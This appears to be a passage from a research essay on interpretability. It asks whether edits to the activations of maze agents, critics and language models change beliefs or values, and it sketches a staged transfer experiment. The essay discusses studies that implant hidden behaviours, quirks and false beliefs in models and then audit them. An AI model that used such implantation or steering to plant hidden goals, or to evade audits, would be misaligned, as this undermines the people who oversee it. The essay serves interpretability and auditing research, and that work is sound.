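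The same doubt applies to a "top-right vector". The researchers built it by comparing a maze with a version in which a path reached further into the top-right corner. Adding the vector drew the agent to that corner, and they suggest it raises the priority of going there. But the two mazes differ in whether the corner is reachable, so the vector may instead make the network represent the corner as open.

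Testing whether evidence corrects the edit can't show whether the edit changed a belief or a value here. The network has no memory and the researchers have to reapply the edit at every move, so any edit would resist correction. A more useful test would be to train a network for which the location of the cheese matters in more than one way. For example, a coloured border could indicate whether cheese is good, harmful or irrelevant. The researchers could then move the signal in the channels that track the cheese.

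| Meaning of the border | If the edit moved a belief about the cheese | If the edit moved the goal |
|---|---|---|
| Fetch the cheese | Goes to the edited location | Goes to the edited location |
| Avoid the cheese | Avoids the edited location | Goes to the edited location |
| Fetch a key and ignore the cheese | Goes to the key | Goes to the edited location |

The existing network learned only the first row. Cheese was always worth reaching, so training did not reward the network for separating "the cheese is here" from "go here". The belief interpretation may describe the channels' input better even if the network has no separate goal for them to feed into.

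In some agents, the representation of the world also determines reward by design. *Demystifying the Mechanisms Behind Emergent Exploration in Goal-conditioned RL* (2025) describes an agent whose internal reward is the similarity between its representations of a state and of the goal. To control where the agent went in a four-room maze, the researchers gave one patch the same representation as the goal and, in another experiment, gave a whole room the opposite representation. Such an edit changes how the agent represents a place and, as a direct result, how rewarding that place is.

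Observers can misread unedited agents in the same way. Some maze agents seemed to prefer an object with the right colour to one with the right shape. Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, trained more than 1,000 agents in a simpler version of the maze and tested them in over 10 million episodes. They traced the apparent preference to how the agents had learned to detect the goal object, so an observer who called it a value would have mistaken a quirk of perception for a preference.

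### Agents with more than one target

A follow-up to the cheese study used Heist, a game in which the agent collects a blue, a green and a red key to open matching locks and then reaches a gem. The researchers trained a smaller network with five convolutional layers. In a test maze with no locks and one item in each of four arms, the agent still went for the blue key first 93% of the time.

Here the same channels responded to all four items, at different strengths, and the researchers found no separate set for each item. Adding 4.8 to every activation in the last convolutional layer made the agent take the green key first 94% of the time. Subtracting 5.8 made it take the red key first 52% of the time. Steering it to the gem was harder in that layer, but a similar edit to the first layer worked 50% of the time.

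This edit may have changed a value by making green more desirable than blue, or it may have changed a belief. The network's activations are strongly negative early in a normal game and rise as the agent collects each item, so raising them all may make the network represent the game as further along, with the blue key already collected. A researcher could test which it was by putting the green key behind a blue lock. If the edited agent walks up to the lock without first fetching the blue key, the edit has probably changed what the agent represents about its progress. If it fetches the blue key to reach the green one, a change of value is more likely. The edit could also disturb the network in some other way, since the researchers acknowledge that the edit may not use the mechanism that normally selects a target.

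A second edit looks more like a change of salience. Negative activations cover the parts of the maze that the agent still has to visit. When the researchers set these activations to zero in three of the four arms, the agent always went to the fourth. It still avoided the edited arms when they shuffled the items. The edit therefore doesn't seem to change the worth of any particular key. It may make the agent neglect a region or value that region less. To separate these possibilities, researchers could place two keys next to the agent and see whether its usual preference returned.

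*Searching for Goals* describes probes trained on the activations of a transformer agent in Craftax, a game of gathering and crafting, to identify which of several goals the agent was pursuing. The probes were accurate, but so were probes trained on the raw observations. Editing the activations along the probe directions did not make the agent pursue other goals.

The evidence doesn't quite support the write-up's conclusion that the agent appears not to represent explicit goals. If the observation shows what the agent should do next, a probe can't distinguish a stored goal from a copy of the observation. Probe directions also worked poorly for editing DreamerV3, so the failed steering is weak evidence too.

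Editing weights worked much better. The researchers trained the agent further with a different reward, such as one for killing cows only, and then copied the weights that had changed most into the original agent. Copying between 500 and 50,000 of the roughly 5 million weights was enough for the original agent to match the retrained one on the new task. They interpret these weights as "goal-conditioned reflexes" tied to particular goals, and found no common mechanism that they could redirect to any goal. *Looking for goal representations in an RL agent update post*, which describes an earlier project of this kind, explains that redirecting an agent's search requires finding the agent's internal encoding of the desired goal. An agent made of separate reflexes may have no such encoding.

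### Facts inside estimates of value

A network trained to estimate future reward can also learn rules about its environment. In *Visualizing the World Model in an Agent's Value Function*, Naderi, Akherati and Chen (2026) studied the critic of an agent that had learned Crafter without a separate world model. They changed one or two things in an observation and recorded how the critic's estimate changed.

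In Crafter, the agent needs an iron pickaxe to collect a diamond. The researchers compared four versions of the same scene: with both the pickaxe and the diamond, with only one of them, or with neither. The critic gave the version with both the highest value estimate in 95.61% of cases, compared with 25% expected from random ranking. It also rated a ripe plant, which the agent can eat for a reward, above an unripe one in 99.31% of cases.

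Naderi and colleagues take this as evidence that the critic contains a world model. The result shows that the critic's estimates depend on the game's rules, but the critic could have learned that a diamond and a pickaxe together predict reward without representing what happens when the agent uses the pickaxe. If the rule exists only as part of a value estimate, a researcher can't edit the belief that diamonds require pickaxes without also editing how much reward the agent expects.

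The critic's estimate of the remaining reward also depended on the agent's inventory. Replacing an early inventory with a late one lowered the estimates in both early and late scenes for 89.1% of the pairs tested. Owning a tool usually means the agent has already collected the reward for making it, so an edit that made the network represent an extra tool could lower the estimated value of a scene even though the tool is useful.

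Luo and colleagues found value estimates that were easier to read but often didn't determine the choice. They tested three language models, which had learned mainly from text, as agents on a five-by-five grid with hidden obstacles. A probe read which move would bring the agent closest to the goal, given the part of the map the agent had seen. In 34.2% to 58.3% of situations, depending on the model, the probe identified the best move while the model chose a worse one. The reverse happened in at most 1.8%.

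Steering along the probe's directions had small and inconsistent effects. Natural Value Transport, which learns how activations differ when the available actions differ in value, worked better. In a simulated shop, combining it with the probe raised one model's average reward from 0.358 to 0.452.

This is weaker evidence for a separate, editable value representation than it appears, because "value" here means expected success, which depends on facts as well as on what the agent pursues. On the grid, Luo and colleagues learned their edit by comparing observations in which a cell was blocked with observations in which it was free. The goal stayed the same, so the edit captures how the network responds to a fact about the grid. By the definitions used for modular agents, it is closer to a belief edit than its name suggests.

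### Separable parts or context-dependent habits

The best argument that capable policies will develop separate beliefs and goals is that separation reduces how much they have to learn. Suppose an agent must pursue any of 50 goals in any of 1,000 mazes. If it learned each combination separately, it would have to learn 50,000 responses. An agent that represents the maze and the goal separately can use the same map for every goal and the same goal in every maze. If someone adds a wall to a maze, the agent has to learn about the wall only once, not once for each goal.

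The extraction theorem of Richens and colleagues supports part of this argument. It shows that if an agent succeeds at enough multi-step goals, its policy determines an accurate world model. Letcher and colleagues suggest that training on a rich enough set of goals leads agents to learn a unique model of the environment. Some of the necessary parts can appear even when an agent trains on a single task. The Sokoban network's kernels encode the effects of moves and work for boxes and targets anywhere on the board.

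*In Defense of Wrapper-Minds* accepts that agents may go through a stage of having many context-dependent drives, but argues that further training pushes them towards one goal that applies in every context. If so, the maze agent's mixed motives would reflect limited training or ability, and the distinction between beliefs and values would become clearer as agents improved.

The opposing view is that training rewards successful action, so it does not favor separating facts from goals if a direct association works as well. Mini and colleagues interpret the maze agent through shard theory, which holds that training produces many drives, each activated in situations like those in which it was rewarded. In that agent, the cheese's influence depended on where it was and how close it looked, and different cheese-tracking channels had different effects. One of the researchers adds that reaching the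 top-right region did not by itself earn the reward, because the cheese could be anywhere within it. If training simply selected the goal that earned the most reward, the agent should have learned to go to the cheese every time.

On this view, there may be no clear answer to whether an edit changed the agent's belief about cheese or its desire for cheese. The network could contain a rule like "if there is cheese-coloured input near the top right, move towards it", whose condition and response work only together. An edit to the condition would count as a belief edit if other rules used the same signal, and as little more than a changed habit if none did. More capable agents wouldn't necessarily lack such rules, since an agent can become more capable by acquiring more of them.

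The existing evidence favours the view that several of these networks rely on habits, but it comes from tasks with little need to separate facts from goals. Reaching the cheese was always rewarded, the keys always came in the same order, and every Sokoban level had the same objective. The argument for separation applies most strongly to agents that must pursue many goals in the same environment, which none of these maze, Heist or Sokoban networks had to do.

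For a direct comparison, a researcher would train one architecture twice in the same mazes, once with a single goal and once with a different goal in each episode. The researcher would then edit the representation of a wall and test the second agent under every goal. If the agent plans as though the wall were gone under every goal, "belief" is an accurate label for the edit. If it does so under only 30 of 50 goals, the network has a partly shared map, and the accuracy of the label depends on which goals the researcher tests.

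## Whether tests built on known cases carry over to other networks

A test could label every edit in a modular agent correctly and still be useless on an end-to-end policy. The policy may lack something the test measures, or the same measurement may mean something different there. Nobody appears to have tried carrying a test of belief and value edits from one to the other, but researchers have tried similar transfers with other networks whose workings they knew in advance, with mixed results.

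### Measurements that both kinds of agent can supply

The easiest test to build for DreamerV3 would classify an edit as a change in belief if the decoded maze changes, and as a change in value if only the predicted reward changes. This test can't be used on the Sokoban or cheese networks, which have no decoder or reward predictor. A researcher could train a decoder on their activations afterwards, but that decoder would have the same limits as any other probe.

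A test meant for both kinds of agent has to rely on measurements that both can supply:

| Measurement | How to take it | Main weakness in an end-to-end policy |
|---|---|---|
| Responses to altered mazes | Run the agent with and without the edit in a fixed set of mazes, and compare its action probabilities | The policy may not know how to respond to the alterations |
| Probe readings | Train a probe for a variable such as the coin's position, and see how far the edit moves the reading | The probe may be less accurate, and a probe for value has no obvious training data |
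| Persistence | Stop applying the edit and count the steps until behaviour returns to normal | The result depends on what kind of memory the policy has |

The altered mazes require the least access to the network, but the agent has to be able to interpret them. A planning agent can use a new reward as soon as its reward predictor registers it. An end-to-end policy has learned about only the objects it met in training, so the extra prize at A must be one of them. Training it on a new prize would change its weights, so the researcher would be testing a different network.

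Raw activations can't be compared across networks, because unit 55 in one network has no connection with unit 55 in another. The researcher has to use a probe to convert them into a measure both networks share, such as how many squares the coin appears to have moved. Even then, a weak probe gives too small a reading. If the probe is an ordinary linear regression with an R² of 0.95 in one network, a real move of 10 squares shifts its reading by about 9.5 on average. If the R² is 0.6 in a second network, the same move shifts the reading by about 6. A test that requires a shift of 7 squares would work in the first network and miss most belief edits in the second. Dividing each measured shift by the shift that a real move produces in the same network would correct for this.

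Persistence carries over to other networks least well of the three. Belief edits can outlast reward edits in DreamerV3 only because of how its modules are connected. A recurrent end-to-end policy could keep an altered preference in its memory just as easily as an altered belief, and a test trained to classify lasting edits as belief edits would mislabel the preference. The same test would label every edit to the cheese network a value edit, because that network has no memory.

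### Transformers with known circuits

*Tracr* (Lindner, Kramár and colleagues, 2023) describes a compiler that turns a short program into the weights of a transformer. Each variable in the program gets dimensions in the network that no other variable uses. One program calculates what fraction of the letters so far are "x". In the compiled network, one dimension records whether the current letter is an "x" and another holds the fraction, so anyone who edits either dimension knows for certain which variable they changed.

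Ordinary networks are rarely this tidy, so Lindner and colleagues compressed some of the compiled ones. They froze the original weights and trained a single matrix to represent the network's internal state in fewer dimensions, penalising differences from each layer's original output. The letter-counting network's internal state could be reduced from 14 dimensions to 6 without noticeably hurting performance.

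A network that sorts numbers also stayed almost perfectly accurate after compression, but its layers' outputs changed. Their average cosine similarity to the original outputs was around 0.8, where 1 would mean the same direction. The original network had a separate dimension for each position a number could move to, while the compressed one seemed to store the position as a single quantity. Lindner and colleagues conclude that the compiler's labels are no longer exact. This happened even though the training explicitly discouraged changes to the layers' outputs, so the labels are likely to be even less accurate in a network that only has to copy an agent's actions.

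In *InterpBench*, Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) instead choose a circuit, assign each of its steps to a part of a new transformer, and train the transformer to follow those assignments. During training, they run the transformer on one input, replace one part's activations with those from another input, and train it to give the answer the circuit would give after the same replacement. They also replace activations in parts with no assigned step, and penalise the network if its answer changes. Without this penalty, the unassigned parts end up doing some of the computation.

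InterpBench contains 86 of these networks. To see how realistic they are, Gupta and colleagues ran ACDC, a method for finding circuits, on InterpBench, compiled and ordinarily trained networks for each of 11 tasks. They removed everything ACDC rejected and measured the remaining accuracy. Accuracy on the InterpBench networks tracked accuracy on the ordinarily trained networks more closely than accuracy on the compiled networks did.

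Gradients in the InterpBench networks were very small, possibly because training continued until every replacement gave the right answer. Gupta and colleagues suggest that the small gradients could explain why two methods that rely on gradients did badly. A method can therefore do badly on such a benchmark because of how the networks were trained.

Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, allow a direct comparison of rankings, because they tested the same circuit-finding methods on a network with a known circuit and on ordinary language models. The task was to complete sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to", where the answer is "Mary". Here are some of the scores:

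| Method | Known circuit (higher is better) | GPT-2 (lower is better) | Qwen-2.5 (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 0.44 | 0.75 | 0.72 |
| Exact patching of each connection | 0.28 | 0.02 | 0.49 |
| Edge attribution with integrated gradients (activations) | 0.81 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| Edge attribution with mean ablation | 0.78 | 0.29 | 0.18 |
| Information flow routes | 0.71 | 0.42 | 0.69 |

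For the known circuit, the score measures how well a method separates the connections that belong to the circuit from those that don't. Nobody knows the correct circuit in the other two models, so the score there measures how much the behaviour of the circuit the method finds differs from the full model's.

Across all ten methods, the rank correlation of these scores is about 0.65 between the known circuit and Qwen-2.5, where 1 would mean the same order, and about zero between the known circuit and GPT-2. Much of the disagreement with GPT-2 comes from exact patching, which Mueller and colleagues ran on fewer examples because it is slow. Without it, the correlation is about 0.35. But the correlation between GPT-2 and Qwen-2.5 is itself only about 0.47, so a known circuit is unlikely to predict the best method for every ordinary model.

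Lindner and colleagues recommend treating success on compiled networks as "a minimum bar rather than a full validation". Gupta and colleagues argue that a method that fails on InterpBench will not give faithful results on the most advanced models. Exact patching did worse than chance on the known circuit and best of all on GPT-2, but the scores and sample sizes differed, so this is inconclusive as a counterexample. Still, if a test fails in a modular agent, the researcher should find out why before discarding the test, because the cause may be peculiar to that agent, such as a short planning horizon.

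### The same behaviour, trained in different ways

The closest evidence on transfer comes from language models trained to have a particular quirk. Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Organism Lottery*, used three quirks that happen to resemble a belief, a value and a matter of salience. Some models had learned false facts about baking cakes, some preferred Italian food, and some kept mentioning submarines in military contexts. The researchers trained each quirk in seven ways and adjusted the training so that models with the same quirk showed it about equally often.

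They then tried to discover the quirks from the models' activations. One of their tools was an activation oracle, a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. It helped identify the quirk correctly 41.1% of the time in the directly trained models. The researchers also made "students" by distillation, training fresh models on text that quirky models had written. The students showed the quirks about as often as their teachers, but the oracle's success rate fell to 16.3%. For students whose teachers had learned from pairs of better and worse answers, it was 5.6%.

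The training method that made a quirk easiest to find also varied between quirks and between the two base models. Changing the order of the training data made little difference for the one quirk tested, so random variation in training probably doesn't explain the results.

Szablewski and colleagues used small models and tested whether a tool could identify the quirk, not whether the quirk was a belief or a value. Their result is still a warning for any test that reads activations, because two networks can behave alike while one is much harder to interpret. Tests based on responses to altered mazes should be less affected, since a good student should respond much as its teacher does.

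Results from other collections of trained models suggest the same thing. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) implanted hidden behaviours in 56 models and found the behaviours easier to uncover when the training used documents about them than when it used demonstrations. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) reports that training a model on one narrow subject leaves signs of that subject in its activations, even when it reads unrelated text. A tool may succeed by picking up these signs, which would be much fainter after ordinary training.

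*Pando* (2026) is more encouraging. It compares interpretability methods on models trained with three text formats, 240 models for each, and the ranking of the methods stayed mostly the same across formats. But researchers trained all of these models for the purpose, so the result doesn't extend to networks that learned in the ordinary way.

### Facts implanted in language models

In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) tested whether language models really believe false facts that researchers have given them, for example that cakes normally bake at 450°F instead of 350°F. They checked whether the model uses the fact in tasks that only indirectly involve it, such as estimating a bakery's maintenance budget, whether it keeps to the fact when challenged, and whether its activations represent the fact as they represent things it learned normally.

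They compared three ways of implanting a fact: stating it in a persuasive prompt, editing specific weights, and training the model on tens of thousands of invented documents written as if the fact were true. Weight editing did badly throughout. Prompting made models use the fact in related tasks, but they often abandoned it under pressure. Models trained on documents usually passed all three tests, except when the fact was absurd. One model trained to believe that gravity follows an inverse cube law used that law to solve physics problems, but identified it as false when asked to criticise a text that stated it.

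Prompting is the method most like an activation edit, because it leaves the weights unchanged. An ordinary truth probe classified most prompted falsehoods as true, although the models gave them up when challenged, so a single measurement can mislead. Slocum and colleagues then trained stricter probes to separate implanted falsehoods from true statements. These detected most of the falsehoods but missed the most plausible ones implanted through documents. Even when a strict probe detects a falsehood, the model may still believe it, because the probe may be responding to something else about the invented documents, such as how often they express surprise.

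In *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, Sutradhar and Roger (2026) trained a single model to accept whatever fact appears in a marked part of its prompt. They counted a response as a success if it acted on the fact without citing the prompt as the source. On simple questions about facts the model had not seen in training, the success rate rose from 0.09 for the original model to 0.65 after training on 100 facts and 0.86 after training on 10,000. The trained model was still easier to talk out of a fact than a model trained only on documents about that fact.

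Sutradhar and Roger then rewarded the model for not citing the prompt, which raised its scores further. They warn that this makes the scores harder to trust, because the training targeted what the scores measure. Selecting belief edits by the detour test would make that test harder to trust for the same reason.

How deeply a model holds a belief is also a separate question from whether it is a belief at all. A model that merely liked hot ovens might put 450°F in every recipe and defend it in an argument, but unlike a model with the false belief, it should still estimate that most bakeries use 350°F. Slocum and colleagues acknowledge that they implanted only factual beliefs, not normative ones. No published study appears to have run their tests on implanted preferences, although the cake and Italian food models would be a natural place to start.

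### Steering as a change of belief

In *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026) argue that activation steering changes how strongly a language model believes in a "latent concept". On this account, most successful edits would change beliefs rather than values. In most of their experiments, the concept was a persona, such as a psychopathic one. They showed the model up to 128 examples of answers that fit the persona, then asked whether it would make various statements.

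In their account, the examples act as evidence for the persona, while steering changes how likely the persona was to begin with. The log odds of the persona, meaning the logarithm of its probability divided by the probability of its absence, are

log odds = a·m + b + γN^(1−α)

Here m is the steering strength, N is the number of examples, and b is the log odds with no steering and no examples. The researchers fit a, b, γ and α to the model's behaviour. The persona takes over when the log odds pass zero. With a = 2, b = −6, γ = 1 and α = 0.5, the log odds reach zero at 36 examples without steering, 16 with a steering strength of 1, and 4 with a strength of 2.

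The formula predicted Llama-3.1-8B's answers very well. For steering strengths left out of the fitting, its predictions had an average correlation of 0.98 with the model's actual probabilities.

If this is right, an edit that makes a model ruthless is a belief edit, because it raises the probability of "the speaker is ruthless". It is a value edit by the definitions used for modular agents. Both descriptions could be correct, because a language model may represent the values of many possible speakers, along with a belief about which of them is speaking.

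Bigelow and colleagues found that when they steered a model away from a persona, enough examples could still bring the persona out. Most people would describe that steering as a change of values. The finding weakens one of the main tests for telling a changed belief from a changed value, which assumes that evidence will correct a false belief but leave a changed value alone.

The good fit doesn't show that steering changes a belief, however, because a change in value would fit the data equally well. Suppose a model chooses each of two answers with probability proportional to exp(U), where U is the value it assigns to that answer. The log odds of the first answer are then U₁ − U₂. If steering adds a·m to U₁, it adds a·m to the log odds, as in the formula. The data do support the claim that the effects of steering and examples add together.

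Bigelow and colleagues tested the account only on concepts with two alternatives, using steering vectors built in one way. The pattern did not hold under very strong steering, and in some models, such as phi-4-mini-instruct, steering had no clear effect. *Where Steering Signals Come From* (2026) finds that the most effective steering vectors come from activations recorded when a model is about to produce the desired behaviour, rather than from text that merely contains it. This suggests that some steering changes what the model is about to do, which would make it more like an edit to a plan.

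We can still distinguish values from beliefs if we ask what a belief is about. An edit that makes a model ruthless should change whether it recommends lying, but not its estimate of how often liars get caught. In a maze agent, an edit to the represented task should change which coin the agent fetches, but not how it gets around the walls. A researcher could label changes in recommendations or chosen coins "value" and changes in estimates or routes around walls "belief" without settling whether the agent's goals are ultimately beliefs about its task.

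### How often a flagged edit is really a value edit

Even a test that transfers perfectly to another network can be wrong about half of the edits it flags there. Suppose that in both networks it flags 90% of value edits (its sensitivity) and leaves 90% of all other edits unflagged (its specificity). In a modular agent where the researcher has made equal numbers of belief and value edits, 90% of the edits it flags are value edits. If only 10% of the edits in the other network are value edits, that share falls to 50%.

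If only 10% of the edits in an end-to-end policy change a value, then 100 of 1,000 edits are value edits, and the test flags 90 of them. It also wrongly flags 90 of the other 900, so half of the 180 flagged edits are value edits. Its negative results are much more reliable, since only 10 of the 820 unflagged edits are value edits.

Improving the specificity helps most. If the test flagged every value edit but its specificity stayed at 90%, only 53% of the flagged edits would be value edits. With a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 99%, the figure would be 91%.

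A second test with the same error rates would also bring the figure to 90% if researchers counted only the edits that both tests flagged. This requires the two tests to make unrelated mistakes, but tests tuned on the same modular agent are likely to make some of the same ones.

The problem is worse when many edits fit neither label, such as edits to the Sokoban network's plans or edits that change the output directly. Suppose that of the 900 other edits, 500 are belief edits and 400 are neither. A test developed only on belief and value edits has an unknown error rate on those 400.

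| Kind of edit | Number | Flagged as value, if the test handles "neither" edits well | Flagged as value, if it flags half of them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value | 100 | 90 | 90 |
| Belief | 500 | 50 | 50 |
| Neither | 400 | 40 | 200 |
| Share of flagged edits that are value edits | | 50% | 26% |

A researcher can't reliably detect this from the number of flagged edits. If a fraction s of all edits are flagged and the error rates from the modular agent still hold, the true share of value edits is (s − 0.1)/0.8. In the third column, 18% are flagged and the formula correctly gives 10%. In the last column, 34% are flagged and it gives 30%, three times the true share.

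Removing some of the "neither" edits first is therefore worthwhile. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, explain how easily an edit can produce activations that never occur naturally. For example, two activations, plotted as a point, might always stay within a circle of radius r. If a researcher takes the first activation from the circle's rightmost point and the second from its top, the combination is √2 times r from the centre, outside the circle, although each value is normal on its own. Grant and colleagues found such departures with three common kinds of edit. Some departures are harmless because they don't affect what later layers compute, but others can activate pathways that the network never normally uses, and the behaviour may still look exactly as the researcher expected.

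*reward-lens* (2026), a software library for studying reward models, measures how far the edited activations are from their usual average, scaled by how much they normally vary in each direction, and flags distances above 2. That threshold is too strict if the activations have many dimensions. For normally distributed activations with 100 dimensions, the typical distance is about 10 even without an edit. A better threshold would come from the distances of the network's unedited activations.

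Comparing targeted edits with random ones can catch more of the edits that change neither a belief nor a value. In an experiment in *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026), steering toward a particular action produced that action in 3.6% of cases, the same rate as steering in a random direction, so any belief or value label for the targeted edits would have been meaningless.

### A transfer experiment in stages

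An experiment could use a series of agents, from a modular agent to an end-to-end policy, each differing from the previous one in a single way. All the agents would learn the same mazes, with gold and copper coins, doors and detours. The colour of a border would show how much each coin is worth in that episode, so that no agent could succeed by always preferring gold.

The first stage uses a modular agent, preferably the version of Dreamer that learns its world model without the task reward and has an added planner. The researcher makes belief edits, value edits and edits that are neither, all with the same range of sizes and durations, and runs the checks for a labelled edit. The tests can use only measurements that the researcher could also take on an end-to-end policy. The researcher develops the tests on some edits, fixes every threshold, and then tries them on edits to different parts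 of the agent in unfamiliar mazes.

In the second stage, the researcher distils the agent into one undivided network, which learns to match the agent's action probabilities in a wide range of mazes. The labels may not carry over to this network. *Distilled Circuits* (Haskins and Adams, 2025) compared GPT-2 with a smaller student distilled from it and found that the student had merged some of GPT-2's internal components, dropped others and relied more heavily on those that remained. One GPT-2 component that tracked earlier numbers in a sequence had no counterpart in the student.

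The researcher should therefore train two students. The first learns only from the agent's actions. The second also learns from the actions, but has designated activations for the coins' positions and worth, trained with the replacement method from InterpBench. Edits to those activations have known labels, even though the student has no decoder or reward predictor. *Circuit Distillation* (2025) offers an alternative to the replacement method, training parts of the student to match corresponding parts of the teacher.

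The third stage uses policies that learned the mazes from reward alone, independently of the modular agent. It needs more than one policy because edits to the same network share its peculiarities, so they aren't independent. With 100 edits of each kind, the margin of error on an accuracy of 90% is about 6 percentage points, but that figure assumes independence. Ten policies with 20 edits each would be more informative than one policy with 200, especially if the ten had different architectures.

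| Stage | Result that would support the method | Result that would sink it |
|---|---|---|
| Modular agent | The tests recover the labels of new kinds of edit, and call output pushes "neither" | Accuracy falls to chance once edits match in size and duration |
| Student with designated activations | Accuracy stays close to that in the modular agent | Accuracy collapses although the labels are known and behaviour is the same |
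| Student trained only on actions | Accuracy falls slightly | Accuracy collapses on edits whose labels pass independent checks |
| Independently trained policies | The tests agree with independently obtained labels in most policies | Agreement is no better than chance, or depends on the architecture |

The labels in the last two rows are the hardest to obtain, because no part of those networks has an assigned role. The researcher can get them from controlled changes to the input. For a belief edit, the researcher records the activations in two mazes that are identical except that the coins are swapped, then adds the difference between the recordings to the activations in another run. For a value edit, the two mazes differ only in the colour of the border.

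These differences could also contain a plan, since swapping the coins normally changes the route. To avoid that, the researcher can record the swap under a border that makes both coins worth the same, so the route stays the same, and then apply the edit in a run where their worths differ. For the value edit, the researcher can record the change of border in a maze where a wall blocks the copper coin, and then apply the edit where the way is open. If the agent changes course, either it has worked out a new route from the edited information or the edit has disturbed it in some other way. Random edits of the same size would help rule out the second explanation.

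Someone could object that the border edit changes a belief about what the border shows. To answer this, the researcher can use a second source of value labels. They copy the policy, train the copy a little further with an extra reward for copper that the border doesn't show, and add the resulting difference in activations to the original. If the tests give both edits the same label, they are probably responding to the change in copper's worth. If the labels differ, the tests may be responding to the border.

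Tests based on altered mazes have the best chance of reaching the last stage, because Szablewski and colleagues found the activations of distilled models much harder to read. If these tests fail there, the researcher should check how the unedited policies respond to real changes. If a policy adapts correctly both when the coins swap and when the border changes, it has some way of handling the two separately, so the tests or the edits are probably at fault. If it can't adapt, it may have no separate beliefs and values for an edit to change.
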